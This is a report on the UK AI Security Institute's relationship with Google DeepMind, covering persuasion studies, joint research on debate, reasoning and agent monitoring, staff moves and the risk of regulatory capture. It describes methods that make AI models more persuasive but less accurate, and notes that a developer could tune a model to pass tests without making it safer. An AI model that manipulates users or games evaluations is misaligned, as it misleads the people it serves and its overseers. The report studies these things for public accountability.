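The idea is persuasive as a warning but hard to turn into a test. Someone has to decide what a user's long-term wellbeing consists of, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has a reliable way to tell a legitimate change of preference from a manipulated one. Most of the available experiments lasted a single session, while the concern is about relationships that last for months. Studying real users over time, as they wanted, would need data that mainly companies hold. This is a good reason for the institute to work with a company, and also a reason to care who controls publication.

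The AI Security Institute had already done related work, publishing a study in September 2024 of whether people want AI systems to be more like humans. In June 2026 it introduced RealityTest, which measures, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

### Summerfield and persuasion

Both studies fall under what the institute calls human influence, Summerfield's main research field there. The largest project was a study of political persuasion published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, a week before the research agreement. A first version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), came out in July. Summerfield and David Rand of MIT were co-senior authors. Five of the ten authors were at the institute and none was at DeepMind.

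Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI model, and then rated the statement again. The model had instructions to win them over to a set position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random, such as telling stories or presenting facts. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the experiments, 19 models argued about 707 issues in more than 91,000 conversations. (The first version gave 76,977 participants, a count that later needed correction.)

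The most effective strategy was for the model to give people a lot of information, which raised their average agreement by 10.6 points compared with the control group. The increase was 8.3 points when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. In one follow-up a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

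There was less support for the common fears that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to them personally and that ever larger models will become irresistible. Information about the user, such as their age, politics and initial opinion, added less than half a point on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.

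The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion the most, and let it choose among at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore use this kind of later training to build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards.

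The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Of 466,769 factual claims checked, 81 per cent were accurate. Another AI did most of the checking, and its judgments agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78 per cent with other strategies. False claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, since another model told to invent information made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model giving more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

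A survey is a favourable setting for persuasion because participants are paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not know whether people would hold long political arguments with a chatbot in their own time. But participants needed only two turns of conversation to earn the fee, and they stayed for seven on average.

Later studies have moved closer to real-world conditions. In April 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used two experiments with 17,950 responses in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* to test whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think, and found that it can. Summerfield was again an author. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive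 than the experts, at least in writing.

The models listed in the 2025 study came from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, with none from Google or Anthropic. The choice may have depended on which models the researchers could use or retrain, but it left the institute without public figures on how persuasive Gemini was. Google DeepMind has its own reasons to study persuasion, since it has added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework.

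At DeepMind, Summerfield had approached the same subject from the opposite direction. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), he and his colleagues trained an AI to mediate in groups of people who disagreed about social and political issues. Each person gave an opinion, the AI drafted a statement that the group might accept, and the AI revised it after people criticised it. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and many moved closer to a shared position.

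The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* lists Summerfield last among the study's 12 authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. The study appeared in Science in October 2024, eight months after Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment at the institute. The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024) described the study as Google DeepMind's work. Its introduction called Summerfield an Oxford researcher and did not mention the institute.

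Both lines of research use large samples of British people, political questions and AI-written text that changes opinions. The mediator had to find a position that the group could share, while the persuasion experiments fixed the position in advance. Experience of building the mediator would have helped in recognising the dangers of AI persuasion. Apart from debate, this is the clearest case of DeepMind research carrying over into the institute's work.

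### Joint publications

By December 2026, the known research by people from both organisations included five publications. The first three came out before the agreement.

| Publication | Date | Subject | People from the lab | People from the institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | February 2025 | Wellbeing | Gabriel | Kirk, Summerfield |
| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | June 2025, corrected July 2026 | Debate | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving |
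| Korbak and colleagues | July 2025 | Written reasoning | Eleven authors | Six authors, including Korbak and Irving |
| *Debate is efficient with your time* | February 2026 | Debate | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving, Marshall |
| Study of monitoring AI agents in use, described by Shah and Farquhar | By July 2026 | Control | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Not named in the summary |

The monitoring study is the closest match to an announced topic. Shah and Farquhar said that if written reasoning becomes unreadable, they expect to rely next on control, and the study with the institute examined the practical difficulties of monitoring for that purpose. They did not attribute the study to the December agreement, and the two teams may have begun it earlier.

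Their summary lists no joint work on jobs or wellbeing. This shows little, because their team works on severe risks from advanced AI and other parts of the lab would probably handle those subjects. One year is also a short time for a labour market study. Still, the agreement promised joint publications, and neither organisation has made it easy to see which publications came from it.

### Staff, interests or policy

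Neither organisation listed debate, Irving's main joint project with his old colleagues, or persuasion, Summerfield's main project at the institute, among the agreement's topics. If the movement of staff had shaped the agreement, its topics should reflect that work. Mudigonda apparently joined the institute in 2026, too late to have influenced its side of the agreement. Debate may have been left out because the people involved were already working together and needed no agreement, but in that case the agreement was meant for other work.

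The inclusion of wellbeing is the best evidence that shared staff influenced the agreement. Summerfield worked at DeepMind until 2023 and then co-wrote the founding paper on the topic with a DeepMind researcher. The link is still imperfect, because Kirk was the paper's lead author and the institute left the topic out of its own announcement.

Shared interests explain the work on reasoning better than staff moves do. Researchers at competing companies had already agreed that readable reasoning was useful and easy to lose. The institute needed the companies' cooperation to study it, and the companies had reason to want a common standard, because a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable while its rivals did not might fall behind. Google DeepMind would have had these reasons whoever was the institute's chief scientist.

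Government policy best explains why the institute and the lab made a formal agreement, and why they did so in December 2025. They announced it alongside a much larger deal, and both described it as part of that deal. The government had already signed similar documents with two of Google's rivals. The choice of employment as a research topic also fits this explanation. Neither organisation cited an earlier joint paper on the subject, but ministers wanted to know how AI would affect employment, and the wider deal lists economic effects among the topics for the two sides to discuss.

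Irving and Summerfield probably made the cooperation easier, since they knew their former colleagues at the lab and how they worked. Without them the government would very likely still have signed an agreement with Google DeepMind, though perhaps one that didn't mention wellbeing.

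## Departures from the institute and moves back to the lab

Geoffrey Irving, the best-known person to have moved from DeepMind to the institute, announced on 15 May 2026 that he was leaving the institute, citing family reasons. He did not return to DeepMind. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research, and would keep an advisory role at the institute.

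### Irving's new organisation

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called his role at the institute his favourite job so far and wrote that his reasons for joining still held. He thought working inside government had become easier because each success earned the staff more freedom to work their own way. He also invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job". He mentioned no disagreement with the institute.

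The nonprofit launched as Sequent and later renamed itself Resolution. It brought together members of the institute's Alignment Team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, with some researchers in London and Melbourne, and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

Three of the seven founders came from the institute: Irving; Jacob Pfau, who had co-written the institute's sketch of a safety case based on debate; and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. More researchers from the Alignment Team joined them. Resolution gave no names or number, but the plural implies that at least five people left the institute for the new organisation. The institute does not appear to have published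 the size of the team, so this could be a modest loss or most of the people working on the subject. In October 2026 the institute was still recruiting in the area, advertising for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents and for researchers to join an alignment red team.

The founders had considered joining an AI company together, which would have given them access to the newest models, good security and a view of how the company trains its systems. They decided against it partly because they may find that alignment is harder than the companies hope, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also share Irving's view that safety research in the companies is too narrow, and believe that newcomers with other plans tend to get drawn into urgent work on current models. They still want to collaborate with the labs, and they expect companies to share unreleased models only with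 organisations that have invested heavily in security. Like the institute, Resolution will therefore depend on the companies' goodwill for access.

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, promised Resolution $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At $1.30 to the pound, the full sum is about £123 million, nearly two years of the institute's funding at its mid-2026 level and more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million. Resolution did not say how many years the grant covers. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

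Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution wants to raise more from a mix of sources later, and expects a great deal of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If it took that money, it would be relying on wealth from companies whose safety methods it considers too narrow. It has not named Google as a current or hoped-for funder.

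The new organisation also competes with the institute for staff. It promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though without the shares that labs offer. It wants a handful of research directors to run their own teams and report to Irving, who in May had offered to pitch the institute to suitable candidates. In October the institute was also inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors on its job board. Resolution's founders acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce and that their hiring may make the shortage worse.

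### Who runs the institute now

The institute does not appear to have announced a new chief scientist by the start of December 2026. In June its website still listed Irving. That month it also began looking for a Chief Research Officer, a job that overlaps heavily with his but carries more formal authority.

The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert describes a co-leader who would decide what the institute studies, deal directly with the AI labs and advise ministers. Applicants needed a significant body of original research on advanced AI. The salary was £230,000 to £240,000, compared with the usual maximum of £145,000 for technical staff. The employer's pension contribution was based on the full £230,000, whereas for technical staff it is based on only part of their pay. It came to £66,631 a year, taking the package to nearly £300,000. The government evidently thought it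 would have to pay much more than usual to attract a scientist of this standing.

The institute also advertised for a permanent director (*Director AISI*) to lead jointly with the Chief Research Officer, run the institute as an organisation and manage its relations with the national security agencies. Henry de Zoete got the job in August. There has been no public announcement of a Chief Research Officer.

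| Post | June 2026 | Start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Chief Scientist | Geoffrey Irving, about to leave | No successor announced |
| Chief Technology Officer | Jade Leung | No successor announced |
| Chief Research Officer | Advertised | No appointment announced |
| Chief Strategy Officer | None listed | Nate Burnikell |
| Research Directors | Christopher Summerfield | Christopher Summerfield, Pawan Mudigonda |

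The AI Security Institute published its November letter to Burnham as coming from its "Directors", de Zoete and Burnikell. Two people therefore seem to share the leadership, as the adverts envisaged, but Burnikell is a strategist and career official, not a scientist with a record of AI research. The institute may still be looking for its Chief Research Officer, or it may have changed its plans or filled the post quietly.

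De Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the government's work on setting up the institute and the Bletchley Park summit, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He was also one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit. From March to August 2026 he advised the technology department on both AI and investment, so he was helping to attract companies before he took over the institute, which tests their products.

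Burnikell had been at the organisation from the start, although UKTN reported in August that he, too, would be joining it. *Nate Burnikell*, his official biography, lists him as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and, most recently, as deputy director of the institute's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. His promotion kept someone in charge who knew the research programme, but it did not replace Irving's scientific expertise.

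Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

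Between mid-May and the end of September, the institute's chief scientist announced his departure, its interim director returned to GCHQ and its chief technology officer stepped back. Of the four people who led its research in May 2024, only Summerfield was still on its list of Research Directors in November 2026. Such rapid turnover could weaken any small research body, but according to the public announcements, none of the three left to work for an AI company.

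### Where other people went

There is no verified case of a named person moving from the institute to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The table lists people whose departure or change of role is public.

| Name | Work at the institute | What came next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Founding member | Left the civil service in August 2024; next employer not stated | UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* |
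| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Interim director general for AI at the technology department, 2025 | Transformer |
| Tom Reed | Pre-deployment testing | GovAI, an AI policy think tank, then 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours |
| Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts | Chief Scientist; alignment research; running the Alignment Project | Resolution, 2026 | Resolution |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Back to GCHQ, August 2026 | UKTN |
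| Jade Leung | Chief Technology Officer | Vice-chair of the institute and part-time fellow at Hoover, September 2026 | Cabinet Office |

Rajkumar had spent two years as a policy adviser and helped to create the institute. When he left, he wrote only that he would keep working on "advancing global progress in AI", which does not identify his next job.

The count of zero moves to companies is probably too low. The institute's website names only its leaders, so an ordinary researcher can leave without any public change. Affiliations on research papers are a poor substitute for a staff list, because a paper often appears months after the work is finished, and someone who goes to a company may publish less or stop publishing. A person who joins a safety team at Google also has no reason to announce it.

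If one in ten of the institute's technical staff left each year, about ten people would leave annually, but the table lists only a handful of researchers and officials over more than two years. Given how many of these staff had large offers from AI companies, it would be surprising if all of them had declined. The lack of named cases is equally consistent with no moves to DeepMind and with several.

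One former British official at the lab, Lucy Lim, came from other parts of government rather than the institute. She is a research scientist in DeepMind's Frontier Safety and Governance team. *Lucy Lim*, a profile by INSA, an American association for intelligence and national security professionals, lists earlier jobs in the Ministry of Defence, the UK Space Agency and the office of NATO's chief scientist. Her career is some evidence of the lab's interest in people with government experience, but not of moves from the institute.

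Changes inside Google could make future moves harder to count. The press reported in August 2026 that Google had moved its AI Responsibility team out of DeepMind. If that is right, someone who left the institute to join that team would work for Google but not for the lab, and a search of DeepMind's staff pages and papers would miss them. It would therefore make sense to also count moves to Google as a whole. The reorganisation would make little difference to how the exit rules apply, since they depend on whether a person had official dealings with the company. It might make the team less attractive to researchers who want to stay close to model development. In its November statement, 10 Downing Street called Hassabis the "Chair" of Google DeepMind, though he has long been its chief executive. That could be a new title or a drafting error.

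### Shares and interests on the way in

Researchers who join the institute as civil servants are bound by the Civil Service Management Code. They must declare any business interest or shareholding, their own or their close family's, that they could advance through their official position. The department can then tell them to sell the shares, hand control of them to someone else or stay out of certain decisions.

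Suppose a team leader at DeepMind joins the institute with £300,000 of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Any further shares she has not yet earned will normally lapse when she resigns. She declares the shares she owns, and she can sell them within days because Alphabet trades on the stock market. Even if she kept them, a bad test result for Gemini would probably not move the price much, since Google makes most of its money from advertising. The conflict of interest is harder to resolve for someone who leaves a privately owned AI company, because its shares can be difficult to sell and their value may depend almost entirely on the models the institute tests.

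Declaring shares does not address friendships or the hope of getting an old job back. The British civil service has no general rule that stops new recruits from working on matters involving their former employer for a fixed period, so managers have to decide case by case. Irving had about four months between the two jobs, but he did not describe the gap as a cooling-off period. The institute does not appear to have published what he or Summerfield declared, or whether either stepped back from any decision about Gemini. In its June advert for a Chief Research Officer, the institute told applicants about security vetting, nationality and the Civil Service Code but did not mention shareholdings or former employers, though the attached candidate pack may cover them.

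### Permission on the way out

The Business Appointment Rules apply when a civil servant takes a job elsewhere, for up to two years after leaving. They are meant to stop officials from favouring a company in the hope of a job, and new employers from gaining an unfair advantage through inside knowledge or contacts. They also apply to jobs at nonprofits.

The department decides for most staff, but an outside body advises on the most senior officials, from directors general upwards. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments did this, and also advised former ministers, until the government closed it in October 2025. Critics had long complained that people could ignore its advice without any real penalty. The government gave the committee's work on senior officials to the Civil Service Commission and its work on ministers to the Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards.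 The Commission also sets the principles for civil service recruitment, including for the institute's Chief Research Officer, so it now has a role in both the hiring and the departure of the most senior staff.

It would probably not handle a research director's departure from the institute. Ilott, by then a director general, was in charge of filling the Chief Research Officer's post, so even that job presumably ranks below his. A research director's application would therefore go to the department, which since July 2026 should be the Cabinet Office.

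A research director who has overseen tests on Gemini and its rivals, for example, should tell her manager early if Google offers her a job, so that someone else can take over decisions about Google while she negotiates. She must then apply for permission to take the job, because she has had official dealings with the company and has seen confidential information about its competitors. If the department approves, it can make her wait before starting and forbid her to lobby the government for Google, use confidential information or work on the company's dealings with the institute.

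A waiting period would deal with only part of what she knows. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro less than eight months apart, so after six months most of her knowledge of rivals' unreleased models would be public or out of date. Her knowledge of the institute's tests would stay useful for longer. A company that knew which questions the testers ask, or which attacks had broken a competitor's safeguards, could prepare its next model for the tests without making it safer. A permanent duty of confidentiality would help more here than a delay, but it is hard to enforce because nobody outside Google could see what she told her new colleagues.

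The process is lighter for junior researchers. Someone who ran Gemini's biological weapons tests would need to apply, for the same reasons as the director. Someone who worked only on the mathematics of debate, and never dealt with Google or saw confidential results, might not need to. The tester's manager would most likely approve her move with a reminder about confidentiality, and perhaps a ban on dealing with her old team for some months. Much stricter rules would hurt recruitment, because the institute relies on people who come for a few years and earn less than they could elsewhere, and fewer would come if they expected to wait a year before taking their next job.

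Irving's move does not fit either example neatly. Resolution is a nonprofit, but it wants access to the labs' models, employs his former staff, and works in a field where the institute gives grants. He also advises the institute while running Resolution. The obvious safeguard would be to keep him out of any decision about money or access for Resolution. He did not describe the terms of the advisory role or mention the exit rules in his farewell post, and neither did Resolution in its launch announcement.

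Departments are supposed to publish summaries of their decisions on members of the senior civil service, but not on more junior staff. If a research director moved to Google, a notice should eventually appear on a government website, if the institute counts the post as part of the senior civil service. A junior tester could follow the rules, get permission and join Google DeepMind without the public ever finding out.

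## The charge of industry capture and the replies to it

The rules on shareholdings and job moves deal with individual conflicts of interest. Critics also worry that the institute as a whole could come to serve the AI companies, even if all its staff follow the rules. Economists call this regulatory capture. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, an established firm may welcome an expensive licence because a new competitor cannot afford one.

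*Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), a report by a House of Lords committee, describes how industry could capture British AI policy. Companies might lobby, or officials without technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of experts from the private sector. The peers also mentioned groupthink, in which one view becomes dominant and nobody challenges it systematically, and referred to the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War. None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. The committee concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing".

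### Capture without a regulator

The institute does not grant licences or make rules, so it cannot favour a company in the way Stigler described. But it decides which risks to study, how hard to attack each model, what to publish and what to tell ministers.

Suppose that ten days before a model's release, the institute's red team gets past the model's protections against helping with biological weapons. The company fixes part of the problem and releases the model on time. The institute cannot stop the release, but it can warn ministers, publish the result or keep quiet. Outsiders could not tell from its silence whether it had been captured, because a careful, independent institute might also keep quiet to avoid showing attackers where to look.

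The AI Security Institute's secrecy makes the charge hard to prove or refute. The institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. In September 2026 a Bloomberg columnist wrote, in a piece that Mint carried, that its staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries about new models only in private. If some staff thought the institute was too soft on a company, the public would probably not hear about it.

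The institute can also be useful to companies without doing anything wrong. A company that can point to government testing has an answer to its critics, as Google showed in August 2025. An expert body without powers can also be used as an argument against creating one that has them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarised a report that urged the government to resist calls to make the institute a regulator. The report called for an independent research body at arm's length from ministers.

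One of them was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped create the AI Security Institute. The contributors included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Rebecca Stimson of Meta, and Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement of its research agreement with the institute. The companies clearly had an interest in this advice, but it may still have been good, and other contributors came from universities and think tanks. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wanted the institute to stay out of regulation, but only if there was also a new regulator with real powers. The Tony Blair Institute's report opposed a new regulator for AI in general, which is the part of its advice that would suit the companies most.

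Staff who have worked in industry, or hope to, could bias the institute by bringing the industry's assumptions with them or by going easy on a company that might hire them. The institute might also hold back because it needs companies' cooperation to get access to their models. That pressure would exist even if it had never hired anyone from DeepMind, though its staff might give way more easily to former colleagues.

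### Assumptions that recruits bring with them

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told peers in September 2023 that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he meant large technology companies that wanted to keep their models closed so that nobody could disrupt them. Hogarth also gave evidence at that session, but Lawrence did not accuse the staff of Hogarth's taskforce of anything.

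Other critics objected to the focus on catastrophic risk. The House of Lords committee reported concern that people worried about catastrophe, often those who had built the models, were dominating the debate on AI safety, which could draw attention away from copyright, bias and unreliable answers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "government-protected cartel" that would use speculative claims about risk to escape competition. The firm invests in technology companies and had its own reasons to oppose rules, but the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made a similar argument.

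The institute's later history partly fits this criticism, because its remit no longer included bias after February 2025. But a minister announced that change, and no public evidence connects it to staff from DeepMind. Summerfield continued to study the social effects of AI afterwards.

The usual reply is that the government has nowhere else to find the expertise. Hogarth and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers that the public sector had limited knowledge and needed closer links with industry, including staff exchanges. The peers largely agreed and wanted to encourage such links, provided that the government also adopted stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute presented its leaders' careers at OpenAI and DeepMind as an advantage, and described itself as "like a startup in the government".

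This reply has weakened since 2023, because the institute has also hired from elsewhere. But few people outside the companies have trained a very large model. Hiring academics would not guarantee distance from industry. Lawrence's own post is the DeepMind Professorship of Machine Learning, and Summerfield worked for DeepMind while he was a professor at Oxford.

A related reply is that insiders know what the companies hide, so a body with no former insiders might not know what to ask. Evidence that MPs heard in 2026 gives this some support. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees of AI companies questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

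But the same contracts may stop a recruit from telling the institute what she knows, and her knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left DeepMind in 2023 could not describe from memory how Google trained a model in 2026. General experience lasts longer, such as knowing how a developer might tune a model to do well on a test without making it safer.

The best available study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts were mainly worried about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

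| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Cultural capture means that officials come to see the world as the industry does. This can happen through status, when they defer to people they admire. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American officials trusted the banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

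The numbers in the table count how many experts raised each channel and do not measure how often it works. The study is also about the United States, where companies lobby lawmakers over bills. It still has some bearing on the institute, because agenda-setting was the channel the experts mentioned most, and choosing what to study is one of the institute's few powers. Irving certainly influenced that choice, most clearly by bringing debate with him. But his influence does not look much like an industry view, since he publicly accused the companies' safety teams of groupthink.

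Wei and his colleagues also recommended building up technical expertise in government as a protection against capture, which is what the institute was set up to do. In practice, the question is whether anyone inside government can challenge the experts it hires. In August 2025 Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would answer directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and split her time between the two jobs. This let the institute's evidence reach Downing Street directly, but it also meant that Leung was advising on evidence she had helped to produce. The peers had asked in 2024 for systematic challenge and outside criticism in making AI policy. They said the minister who gave evidence did not suggest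 any stronger safeguards.

### Hopes of a job in industry

Complaints about individuals have mostly concerned senior people with ties to Anthropic. No one appears to have published an accusation that Irving, Summerfield or another former DeepMind employee made the institute lenient towards Google. The parliamentarians who wrote to Hassabis in 2025 criticised his company, not the institute's staff.

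The House of Lords committee used Hogarth as its example because he had invested heavily in AI companies before he took charge of the taskforce. The technology department said publicly that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It gave no deadline for confirming that he had done so, and the peers thought there was too little public information about the arrangements. They also said that nothing suggested a link between his investments and government policy. They recommended that people in such jobs publish a statement within six months confirming that they had dealt with their conflicts of interest.

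The government replied in May 2024 that everyone who joined the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest, which the department then handled under an agreed process. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, answered the same day that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. She wrote that even an unfounded impression of closeness between officials and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She was right that declarations are not enough, because nobody has to declare a job they only hope to get.

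Two people who had shaped AI policy later took roles at Anthropic, including Rishi Sunak, who created the institute and became a senior adviser to the company after leaving office. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, officials noted that he had met the company once, at a roundtable, and might have come across it at larger events. They saw "no suggestion" that he had acted in office in the hope of getting the job.

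The other was Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a 4 September letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would consider any conflict too serious to manage by keeping someone out of particular decisions. ARIA is not part of the institute, but the same question applies to a research director who oversees tests of a former employer's models.

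Defenders point out that recruits gave up money to join. Mint's columnist wrote that many of the institute's staff had taken pay cuts, and that it has no commercial conflicts of interest. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Hogarth called the sale of his Anthropic stake an "expensive" choice and added, "I've got a mortgage". Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026, so a stake worth $100,000 then could have grown to over $22 million, before dilution by later investors.

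The pay cut is good evidence that people did not join for the money, but it doesn't show much about what they will want when they leave. Someone who gives up a large salary for a two-year "tour of duty" has more to gain from going back to industry than someone who never had such a salary. Studies of other public bodies have found mixed evidence on whether the prospect of an industry job changes how people do their work.

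The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the American patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), studied examiners who later joined firms, mostly law firms, whose patent applications they had judged. The examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the approval rate. An examiner who approved 68 out of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 76 to 80 from her future employer.

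Much of the examiners' leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. This is hard to explain as examiners simply recognizing good firms.

Evidence from banking regulation gives the charge less support. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), traced the careers of American bank regulators from a large collection of public CVs. If banks rewarded lenient officials with jobs, more officials should have left for the private sector when enforcement was weak. The researchers found that more people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. They thought this fitted "regulatory schooling", their term for the idea that strict and complicated rules make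 people who understand them more valuable to banks. Officials would then have a reason to be demanding, though perhaps also to make the rules more complicated than necessary.

A government lawyer who wants a job at a defence firm might go easy on its clients, or might try to impress the firm by winning. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, tested for both effects at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. The researchers followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by, for example, the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, the evidence fitted lawyers trying to impress firms with their skill, but the researchers could not rule out leniency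 in some smaller groups.

Career incentives differ between jobs at the institute. A red-team researcher who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has a result that any AI company would value on a CV, so she has a career reason to be tough, which makes her comparable to the SEC lawyers. A manager who decides how to word a finding about Gemini, or whether to publish it, is more like the patent examiners. Being tough in public may annoy a future employer, and outsiders don't see the cases where the manager was lenient.

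Patent examiners also make far more decisions, and the result of each one is on record. By my calculation, using the usual statistical requirements, a researcher would need more than 400 decisions about future employers, and as many about other firms, to reliably detect an 8.5-point difference like the one above. The institute had tested just over 30 models by December 2025, and most results are confidential. The lack of measurable favouritism at the institute is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

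These studies are about officials' future employers, whereas the main worry about DeepMind's alumni is that they will favour a company they have already left. No named person is known to have moved from the institute to Google. The patent office, the bank regulators and the SEC also had legal powers that the institute lacks. The studies are a reason to watch future moves to Google closely, but they provide little evidence about Irving or Summerfield.

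### The need for access

Criticism of the institute's dependence on voluntary access has been more common, and much of it would apply whoever worked there. The institute changed its name on 14 February 2025. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the technology industry, responded that day with a statement from its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She was worried that governments were adopting advanced AI for defence, and that the AI Security Institute would subject it to "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approve it too early. Safety evaluation, she said, "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She did not mention recruits from DeepMind or any other company.

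By that standard the institute moved in the wrong direction. The government signed an agreement with Anthropic on the day of Khlaaf's statement, and the institute's research agreement with Google DeepMind followed ten months later. The government argues that partnership gets faults fixed. When the institute published its trends report in December 2025, Narayan praised it for "working directly with developers to test leading systems", so that they could fix weaknesses before the systems were widely used (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*).

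Both sides have a point, depending on when the testing happens. The institute can test a chatbot that is already on sale without asking the company, just as a consumer magazine can test a washing machine bought from a shop. It did so for its first published results in May 2024. Before release, the institute needs either the company's permission or a law that compels the company to cooperate. Khlaaf's demand is therefore hard to meet for pre-release tests without the statutory powers that ministers have so far declined to create.

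Another way to reduce the dependence is to embarrass developers that refuse testing. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. This would have made it harder for the institute to keep a refusal quiet for the sake of good relations. The government did not adopt it as a general practice, and in January 2026 Narayan replied that he would give no running commentary on access.

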